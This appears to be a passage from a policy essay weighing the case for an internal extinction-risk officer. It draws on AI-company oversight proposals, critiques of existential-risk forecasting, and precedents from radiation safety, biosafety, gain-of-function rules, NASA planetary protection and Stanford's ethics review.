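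ARIA's leaders also choose the committee's members, pay them, and approve its terms of reference. Members receive a fixed rate that doesn't depend on their advice, according to ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance*. In 2026 ARIA said that only the sea ice project had begun. The committee and the chief executive agreed on that project, so nobody has yet seen how the arrangement works when they disagree.

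### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that each leading developer let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and said Anthropic would admit evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

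By November Anthropic had begun working with them, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine the models too, and every frontier company would have to admit evaluators. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

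Amodei also wants courts to be able to hold a company liable for harm it caused through carelessness, even if it complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but says liability is not enough on its own.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that assessments and tests are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can afford but which would ruin the many businesses that build small custom models. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter.

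The strength of Sacks's objection depends largely on which models the law would cover. Amodei's proposals are about frontier models, so a small firm that adapts a model to sort its invoices might have no obligations under them. If legislators lowered the threshold to catch small but dangerous models, the objection would become much stronger.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) made almost the opposite complaint about the September essay. He pointed out that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas Anthropic was volunteering. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to keep growing. The November plan would partly meet his objection by giving the government legal power to stop training. But at the start of December no such law existed, so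 the evaluators at Anthropic were there because the company let them in.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, supports the blocking power with reservations. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects officials to make disputed decisions because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

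### Why outsiders want someone inside

Outsiders often hear about an experiment late, as Wagner did with Brookhaven's collider. The geoengineering committees saw plans earlier, but only because a university or funder had arranged it.

Outsiders also depend on insiders for the facts. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) cites this as evidence that a long report can be incomplete. Evaluators with employee-like access would have less of this problem than a committee that meets a few times a year and reads what the scientists send. But they would spend every day with the people they were judging, which might make them less independent.

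None of the outsiders discussed here has authority worldwide. An American court could not give orders to CERN, and the Swedish Space Corporation could refuse only the use of its own site. Lifland thinks AI development would have to be slowed for many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so American legislation probably would not be enough without an international agreement. Technology developed in a single permissive country could be enough to cause human extinction. But a laboratory's own officer has power over only one laboratory, so these limits are not a reason to leave the decision with insiders.

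For these reasons, many plans for outside control also give work to insiders. Ord allocated about half of his scheme's running costs to the units inside departments, and insisted that these units belong to the departments, not the central office. ARIA's programme team checks each plan before the committee sees it. Amodei would still make companies assess their own models. Some laws already require AI companies to assign responsibility for such work.

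An extinction-risk officer could keep an outside board informed. If a researcher found a worrying calculation, the officer could send it to the board while the experiment was still a proposal. The officer could also tell the board when a safety report changed. If a laboratory hid a dangerous plan, the board would know whom to question. The officer would need less independence than one who made the final decision. But a director could still pressure the officer to send the board a reassuring file, so researchers should also be able to write to the board directly.

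## The case against creating the job at all

Some critics think nobody should do this work. A few of them, mostly talking about AI, think the danger isn't real, so an officer would have nothing to find. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI systems need people to supply their electricity, chips and raw materials, and so would have good reason to keep us alive. A hostile AI could do without people, they wrote, only if machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and power stations, and each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene.

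But somebody has to notice when the world reaches a checkpoint, and an extinction-risk officer at an AI company could do that. The argument also doesn't apply to mirror bacteria, because making them doesn't require chips. Four other objections to creating the job would matter even if some research could kill everyone.

### Nobody knows the probability

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the first objection in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that AI has, say, a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and that all three fail.

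Induction, or reasoning from past cases, lets an insurer estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction requires a reliable theory. It partly works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear tests then help them calculate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Extinction by AI would depend on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

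That leaves subjective estimates, meaning the forecaster's own judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these chances of AI causing human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
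| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates very small probabilities, so it gives little reason to trust one group over the other. For example, two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%.

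An honest forecaster and one who exaggerates every tiny risk would give different forecasts for only about one event in a hundred. On those events, the honest forecaster's expected score is better by only about 0.01 under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck can hide a difference that small until each forecaster has made about 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion. The forecaster who exaggerates could therefore have an excellent record.

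Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and those worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts the probability of an event at zero if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high.

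They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such forecasts, because a government owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably accept. Their argument is only about public policy, and they say forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. So it isn't a direct objection to an AI company appointing its own officer, but it would count against a law requiring companies to appoint one if the law's supporters relied on a forecast.

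The best reply is that an officer can do a lot without a probability estimate. Given a plan to build a mirror bacterium, the officer could ask what would limit its spread if it escaped, and whether the team could make it depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. The answers could change the plan.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. An officer whose duties included looking for ways a pandemic could start might well pass that test. One of their readers pointed out that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is the safer choice.

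But the officer will eventually have to estimate probabilities, because once the team has added its safeguards, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and "small" is too vague when the possible harm is extinction. The risk is easier to estimate for colliders than for AI because physicists have good theories of colliders, but the formula for flawed safety arguments applies to them too.

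### Does a low bar let everything in?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, offers a principle for deciding what to examine when the probabilities are unclear: the more damage a failure could do, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wants the slogan "big bang, low bar" to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

Price suggests commercial aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is still 800 expected deaths, and Price doesn't say whether the limit applies to each model, each year or the whole technology.

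The trouble with the principle is that it seems to admit any doomsday anyone can invent. Suppose a week of an officer's time costs $3,000 and a life is worth $10 million, roughly the sort of figure US agencies use. The week then costs as much as 0.0003 of a life. If p is the chance that a danger is real and h the chance that a week's work would avert it, the week is worth spending when

p × h × 8 billion > 0.0003,

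which means when p × h is above about 4 in 100 trillion. Nobody can show that a made-up story falls below that. A determined crank could fill the officer's diary for years.

Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers you 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that, even multiplied by the tiny probability of receiving it, it seems to be worth more than the wallet. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) say they know of no practical and consistent answer, but suggest that people who study extinction could set a threshold of plausibility.

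An officer could screen out baseless warnings by asking for a mechanism that fits what scientists already know. Suppose someone warns that a laboratory's new dye will turn the oceans to jelly. If they can't suggest a reaction that would do it, and similar dyes have washed into rivers for a century without doing so, the officer can dismiss the warning the same day. The concern that a particle collider might create dangerous strangelets would have passed this test, because it came with such a mechanism.

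With that threshold, the principle is a reasonable rule for deciding what deserves a first look. It isn't a guide to how long to keep looking or when to cancel an experiment, and people who use it that way are relying on an argument that would also justify absurd conclusions. A drawback of the threshold is that the officer would turn away a real danger that nobody could yet explain.

### Taking attention from present harms

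Even if the danger is real, an officer's time may be better spent on something more urgent. The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of extinction does damage by encouraging countries to race to build powerful AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

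Price's paper was partly an answer to this editorial. Some of the field's leading scientists took the risk seriously, and he thought the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss their concerns with the confidence that such high stakes demand. He called its attitude "little short of reckless". Price also saw no need to choose between present and future harms, because anyone governing AI has to deal with both. He accepted that time and money are limited, but saw this as a reason to address them together.

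Richards and colleagues note that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can think about only so many problems. They worry, for example, that a questionnaire about extinction would distract scientists from checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. They don't want all research on extinction to stop, but they deny that it should be a global priority.

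*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in steps. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today.

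Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI funding after 2022, to $25.2 billion, and could also explain the growing worry about extinction. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms. Executives may not dominate the debate, since academics, politicians and many others with no stake in the companies also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk.

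The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if staff can worry about both kinds of harm, an employer can't use the same salary to pay a second person.

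By 2026, critics were saying more about who gained from the warnings. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She wrote that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms.

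In a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru accused AI executives of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed the industry for setting the terms of the debate and thought critics should challenge its framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

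Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks many people at these companies sincerely believe the warnings. But he argues that a decade of such talk has mainly made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" after every warning. Swoboda and colleagues had found no evidence for this same causal claim. Gebru's charge of self-policing fits some of the executives' proposals better than others. It doesn't fit the law Amodei outlined a month after her interview, which would let the government block a training run.

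Most of this criticism is about what people say in public, and an officer who reads proposals doesn't have to speak publicly. The objection that the job takes money and time is harder to answer, though an organisation could reduce both by having the officer look for other serious harms as well. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic harms and lesser ones. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) call for institutions that reduce existing risks while preparing for new ones. They ask why anyone would trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work of dealing with the AI we have.

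An officer in a joint post like this would probably get more practice too. But urgent cases could take up the whole week, leaving no time for work on extinction risk.

### Reviewers who don't pay for delay

An officer who delays a useful experiment isn't harmed by the delay, and the patients who would have had a drug sooner never learn of it. But when an approved experiment goes wrong, the failure becomes widely known. This gives reviewers a reason to be too cautious, as critics say the ethics boards that review research on human subjects have become.

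Lee Green and colleagues described one example in *Health Services Research* in 2006. They had submitted the same observational study to the review boards of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The research staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person.

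Delay can also lead to deaths. Hospitals in Michigan had cut infections in intensive care by about two-thirds, using a checklist of simple steps such as washing hands before inserting a tube into a vein. In December 2007 the surgeon Atul Gawande complained in the *New York Times* that the federal office overseeing ethics boards had halted the programme because the researchers had tracked the results without getting each patient's consent. The office relented early the next year.

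Defenders of research ethics boards can point to the abuse that occurred without them. In a study that ran from 1932 to 1972, US Public Health Service doctors watched hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, suffer from syphilis, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. Congress passed the law behind today's boards two years after the study became public.

Some of the burden is also avoidable. Since 2020, US rules have required most federally funded studies that run at several American sites to use a single board, which would have spared Green's team most of its paperwork. However, neither side knows how much harm the boards prevent. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that the responsible federal agencies had not worked out how to measure whether boards protect people.

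An extinction-risk officer may be less prone to excessive caution than an ethics board. Board members fear a scandal, but nobody would be left to blame the officer for missing an extinction. The officer would, however, hear from angry scientists whose harmless experiments were delayed. That might make the officer too lenient, except about smaller dangers that would leave survivors to complain.

Supporters of the post can also argue that stakes this high justify almost any delay, but that argument needs the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has. Suppose a line of research will save 1,000 lives a year once it is finished, and a review delays it by three months, so 250 people die who would have been saved. In expectation, the review still saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 3 in 100 million (250 ÷ 8 billion). Supporters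 who say that an officer doesn't need numbers can't then use a number to justify the delays. They would do better to keep the review short for the great majority of proposals, which could not plausibly kill everyone.

### Whose catastrophe?

The last objection is that the post gives a few people power over questions that belong to the public. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes that study existential risk when they wrote their paper, criticised their own field for this. They call the field's most influential school the "techno-utopian approach". They say its followers believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, especially in the lives of enhanced "posthumans", and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to reach it.

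These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without major technological progress, his definition would count this as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes this school's ethics. Cremer and Kemp also note that much of the field's money comes from billionaires.

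An officer who used Bostrom's definition might decide that banning a dangerous technology was itself an existential risk. Limiting the job to extinction and large-scale loss of life avoids most of this problem. Cremer and Kemp recommend a similar separation, because people with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad. But they can still disagree about how much risk of extinction to accept in return for a cure or a discovery.

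Cremer and Kemp also worry about harmful responses to risk, including the "Stomp Reflex", their term for governments' habit of using emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where the executive had used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build a vast system of military secrecy.

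Preventing extinction could be used to justify much more intrusive measures. Bostrom has discussed a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anyone who starts building a devastating weapon. A laboratory's officer could hardly impose that, but might demand secrecy or constant monitoring of colleagues, citing a danger that nobody else was allowed to examine.

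Their remedy is democratic: assemblies of ordinary citizens would consider policies on extinction risk before governments adopt them, since those citizens would bear the risk. They argue that democracies are better at preventing famines and less likely to go to war, and that voters are often more cautious than their leaders. Lazar and colleagues similarly ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants superhuman AI. This evidence is about whole countries, though. An assembly could perhaps set the kind of limit Kent wanted, but it could not read every virology proposal.

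The best reply is that without an officer, the power to decide stays with the laboratory's director and the funder, whom the public didn't choose either. An officer who published each assessment, as ARIA does with its committee's advice, would let outsiders challenge it. Cremer and Kemp don't object to looking for dangers or stopping them, and one of their complaints is that scholars of existential risk rarely ask how to halt a dangerous technology.

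### If the officer could only investigate and report

Giving the officer no power to stop work would answer most of the objection about democracy. An officer without a veto can't impose their own view of the future on others, though choosing what to investigate still gives them some influence. The officer would also have to publish their reports, leaving out details that could help someone build a weapon, because the public gains nothing from reports that only the director reads.

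The objection about probabilities would mostly fail too, because nobody needs a forecast to ask how an experiment could go wrong. But it would still apply when the director read the report and had to decide what to do.

Delay would shrink but not disappear. Scientists would still fill in forms and answer questions, and a director with a worrying memo on file might wait for legal advice before going ahead.

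The objection about attention would still mostly apply, since the officer takes the same money and time whether or not anyone acts on the reports. It might even be stronger if the director can ignore every warning, because the organisation may then pay for an officer, take time away from present harms and still run the dangerous experiment.

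## Whether a safety officer can stop a laboratory's work

People who trust an internal safety officer usually want the officer to have the power to stop work, because a director can ignore a memo. Sceptics doubt that any employer would let an employee halt a project it cares about. Several comparable jobs help settle this. In American hospitals, a radiation safety officer can stop unsafe work immediately, but federal rules give biosafety officers no such power. NASA created a separate safety office after losing one space shuttle and gave its engineers more authority after losing another.

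### Radiation safety officers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses hospitals to use radioactive material on patients and research volunteers. The NRC's *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires a hospital's management to appoint a radiation safety officer, who agrees in writing to be responsible for carrying out the safety programme. Management must also set out the officer's authority in writing and give the officer enough "organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to find problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations and check that the corrections are made. The officer can delegate tasks to deputies but remains responsible for the programme.

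If a researcher is preparing radioactive doses behind a cracked shield, the safety officer can stop the work without asking the researcher's head of department or waiting for a meeting. Hospitals that use radioactive material in several ways may also need a radiation safety committee, which includes a nursing representative and a manager who doesn't work with the material.

Radiation officers in industry have similar power. FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography* reproduces the rule for companies that use radiation to look for flaws in welds and pipes. The rule lists "stopping of operations when necessary" among the officer's duties. The Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?* quotes NRC guidance for manufacturers, which calls for the officer to have "independent authority to stop operations" that the officer considers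 unsafe.

The same page quotes the NRC's view that an officer at an institution with a broad licence can't be an expert in everything, and needs only enough basic knowledge to understand most of the work. A university's extinction-risk officer would be in much the same position. But a radiation officer has instruments and legal limits, such as 50 millisieverts a year for most workers, and doesn't have to argue that a dose above the limit is unacceptable. An extinction-risk officer would have no instrument for measuring the chance that a proposed project would cause human extinction.

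The NRC penalises organisations that neglect the post. It proposed a $9,000 fine after finding that the aluminium company Alcoa had no approved and qualified officer, even though Alcoa had promised in writing that it was correcting the problem, according to Van Ness Feldman's *NRC proposes $9,000 penalty for violations*. Organisations that have an officer can also be penalised. The NRC penalised a licensee in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, under an earlier rule that required it to ensure, through its officer, that staff carried out their safety work properly (NRC, 1995). The licensee admitted the violation and asked for a smaller fine.

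In 2025 the NRC, an outside regulator, chose to strengthen a manufacturer's internal safety oversight rather than replace it. It ordered International Isotopes to put an independent, certified radiation specialist on its safety committee until the end of 2028. The company must send the NRC the specialist's qualifications, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Forces Isotopes Inc. to Fix Seven Radiation Safety Blunders*.

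A $9,000 fine is too small to matter to a company the size of Alcoa. But the NRC can also suspend a licence, so a manager who keeps ignoring the officer risks losing the right to use radioactive material. That threat probably gives the officer more influence than the fines do.

None of these cases shows an officer stopping something that management badly wanted to continue. Hospitals must keep records of the officer's appointment and written authority, but the section doesn't require them to record each stop, so it is hard to count how often officers use the power. The section also doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. A separate NRC rule forbids licensees from punishing any employee for raising safety concerns, but a hospital could still replace an unpopular officer and give another reason.

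### Biosafety officers and their committees

The biosafety rules that grew out of Asilomar give most of the power to a committee. Under the current NIH guidelines, a university that does genetic engineering needs a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two with no other connection to the university. Scientists can't begin the riskier kinds of experiment until the committee approves them. Members may not review projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

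The university must also appoint a biosafety officer if its genetic engineering takes place at either of the two highest containment levels, uses more than 10 litres of culture, or involves gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance would allow. The officer sits on the committee, inspects laboratories, reports problems, investigates accidents and gives advice. These are the minimum duties under the guidelines. They do not include stopping work, but a university can add to them. At the University of Michigan, any member of staff, including a biosafety officer, can halt an immediate danger.

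If a safety officer finds a group handling a virus carelessly, the guidelines require the officer to report it but leave the university to decide who can halt the work immediately.

NIH plans to replace these guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover dangerous natural microbes as well as genetically modified ones, and would let one or a few committee members approve lower-risk work. The officer would still inspect, report, investigate and advise, and the draft lists no authority to stop work. NIH took comments until 19 October, and the new policy would take effect six months after it publishes the final version.

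The draft would make committees easier to judge from outside. People currently have to request incident reports under freedom of information law. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), universities would have to post all their incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH. Universities could also report near misses confidentially to a national centre, and NIH could not use those reports to punish them unless the incident had infected someone or released something into the environment.

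Biosafety professionals have asked for more authority. Their professional association, ABSA International (2026), wrote to NIH that biosafety committees should have standing and funding comparable to those of the committees that oversee research on people and animals. It also asked NIH to define the biosafety officer's role clearly. It opposed compulsory advanced degrees or credentials, because some people can't afford credentials or qualify for them until mid-career, and simpler safety programmes may not need them.

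The letter's appendix includes anonymous comments from members. One member wanted the law to require an outside regulator's approval before work could resume after a major safety breach, to prevent management from "simply overriding their own safety officer". The same member thought employers should not be able to add the safety officer's job to someone's existing workload. Only one other member had "liked" this comment, while nine liked a proposal to consider an institution's safety record when awarding grants, which suggests that more of them would prefer a funder's support to a personal veto.

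There is little good evidence on how well the committees work. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* assumes that committees differ greatly with an institution's size and needs, and reports a national survey meant to identify the practices they share. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, researchers contacted 1,096 biosafety professionals in 2024 and received 541 full or partial responses about the oversight of dual-use research. They asked how effective respondents thought various measures were, but did not test whether the committees catch dangerous experiments.

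Outsiders have caught some committees breaking basic rules. In 2005 Edward Hammond, who ran a small campaign group, asked NIH to cut off funding to more than a dozen universities that had not met his request for records. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a repost of a news article, reports that one committee had worked by phone and email until 2004, although NIH required proper meetings with minutes. NIH was investigating every complaint but had not yet acted against any university.

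Hammond's group later found that Texas A&M University had failed to tell federal officials about a laboratory worker who caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006. In June 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered the university to halt work with the most tightly regulated germs and toxins, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Texas A&M already had people responsible for biosafety, but a federal agency stopped the work after a campaigner from outside the university found the problem.

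### Research that somebody could misuse

Ordinary biosafety rules mainly cover accidents. In 2012 the US government told its funding agencies to check their projects for dual-use research, using a list of 15 germs and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. In 2014 it required universities to check theirs too. Each university doing such work needed a review committee and an "institutional contact for dual use research", a named person who answered scientists' questions and dealt with the funders. In 2017 the government added guidance for reviewing research that might create pandemic viruses.

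*Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, published in 2014, describes similar reviews by British funders from 2005 onwards and notes that little was said publicly about how they were carried out. The title's question matters for an extinction-risk officer because a review that finds almost nothing may mean either that there is almost nothing to find or that scientists don't recognise their own work in the definitions.

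The German Ethics Council wanted national legislation, whereas the country's science academy and main research funder preferred to let scientists regulate themselves, partly by giving research ethics committees a wider role (Salloch 2018, *The dual use of research ethics committees*). Salloch argues that professional self-governance is not enough to protect biosecurity.

A new American policy combining the earlier rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for its replacement within 120 days, though the replacement took more than 14 months. The order also told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research until the policy was replaced. NIH then ended funding for such work in certain foreign countries, suspended it elsewhere, and told everyone with a grant to review their ongoing research, according to the University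 of Maine's *Research Compliance* page.

Under the policy that ASPR published in July 2026, universities doing relevant work must name an "institutional contact for dangerous gain-of-function research". Suppose a team wants to grow a flu virus alongside a new drug, and the virus might evolve resistance to it:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project could meet the definition of dangerous research and puts the answer in writing.
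2. If it could, the scientist and a review committee of at least five people, none with a conflict of interest, compare the risks and benefits.
3. The institutional contact certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, under penalty of law.
4. If a federal agency is considering paying for the work, the university sends a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation.
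5. The agency decides. If the team later finds that the work may meet the definition of prohibited research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The contact seems able to block an application by withholding the certificate it needs, but the certificate is about whether the application is honest. A contact who thought an accurately described project was too dangerous would have no obvious reason to withhold it. The scientist who leads the work has the duty to stop it, and also has the most to lose by stopping.

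A scientist or university that fails to spot and report prohibited research could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases where scientists said there was nothing to review. But the policy does not cover most purely computational work, and it gives the contact no special protection from dismissal.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training than ban research that might help prevent disease. Some who favour tighter control also have doubts. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could turn out too lax or too strict. The same article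 quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who expects the policy to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

The largest known halt to laboratory work came from the president's order, not from anyone inside a university. Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, and 虎嗅网 reports that they will stay paused for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A safety officer who knew the laboratories might have distinguished more carefully between projects, but might also have stopped fewer of them.

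Under the policy's timetable, agencies should have issued detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to name their contacts, so it is too early to know how the contacts will use their signatures.

### Guarding Earth against Martian microbes

The job of NASA's planetary protection officer includes preventing a worldwide biological disaster. The officer tries to keep spacecraft from carrying Earth's microbes to other worlds and from bringing anything harmful back. NASA created the post, under an earlier title, in the 1960s. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful changes to Earth's environment from "extraterrestrial matter".

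Under the directive that governed the post for much of its history, the officer had to certify that a mission had followed the rules before it could launch. A spacecraft bringing samples home needed further certificates before it began its return, before it entered the atmosphere and before anyone released the samples. These are natural points at which to stop a mission, and all but the last come before the danger reaches Earth. However, the officer ultimately answered to NASA's administrator.

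An officer can have formal power and still learn of a decision too late to influence it, as happened with the Curiosity rover. In 2011, before launch, engineers opened a sterile box of drill bits and fitted one to the rover's drill, because they worried that a rough landing might damage the mechanism for attaching it on Mars. They had not asked Catharine Conley, then the planetary protection officer, who told the *Los Angeles Times* the next year that they should not have done it without telling her. She put the mission in a less protected category, which barred it from places where Earth microbes might grow, and it launched on schedule.

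Until 2017 the officer worked in the part of NASA that runs science missions. NASA then moved the post to its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, whose success doesn't depend on launching those missions, and kept it there in its 2021 rules for robotic missions. The move removed an obvious conflict of interest. It is hard to say whether it would help in a serious dispute over returning samples, because the main test, bringing rocks back from Mars, is now further off. In early 2026 Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan for doing this. China plans its own mission, but NASA's officer has no authority over it.

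For Martian samples, experts set the kind of advance limit that Adrian Kent wanted for colliders. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle larger than 0.01 micrometres should be below one in a million. The limit applies to the release, not to the harm that might follow, so an engineer can check it without knowing whether Martian life exists or could hurt anyone.

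The White House may also have a say in whether a NASA experiment goes ahead. A 1977 US presidential directive covers federal experiments that people could reasonably allege might have major, long-lasting effects on the environment. The agency must send an assessment to the White House science adviser beforehand, and the president may have to approve the experiment. That wording might well have covered Brookhaven's collider.

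The closest thing to a real test came during the Apollo programme, when scientists could not completely rule out microbes on the Moon. NASA built a quarantine laboratory in Houston and isolated the first Moon-walkers for three weeks. But instead of the capsule being lifted onto the ship with the crew inside, as first intended, a recovery swimmer opened it in the Pacific, which would have let any lunar germs into the sea. The historian Dagomar Degroot, who studied NASA's records, concluded in 2023 that the quarantine probably would not have contained a lunar microbe and that officials knew this. They thought the danger very unlikely, and they also had to meet a deadline and get three tired astronauts out of a hot capsule.

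### Stanford holds back the money

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI tried a gentler way to stop work in 2020, when it began to withhold grants until researchers had completed an "Ethics and Society Review". Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, described its first year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021.

Applicants write a short statement about how their project might harm society, how researchers in their field could reduce such harms, and what they will do about them in this project. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads it and can approve the statement, ask for changes or talk to the team. The institute releases the money only when the process is finished. This review fills a legal gap, because US rules bar the ethics boards that protect research volunteers from considering the long-range effects of applying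 a study's findings.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. The concerns it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and unrepresentative data. It followed up with all six teams seeking large grants and about 29% of those seeking small ones. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

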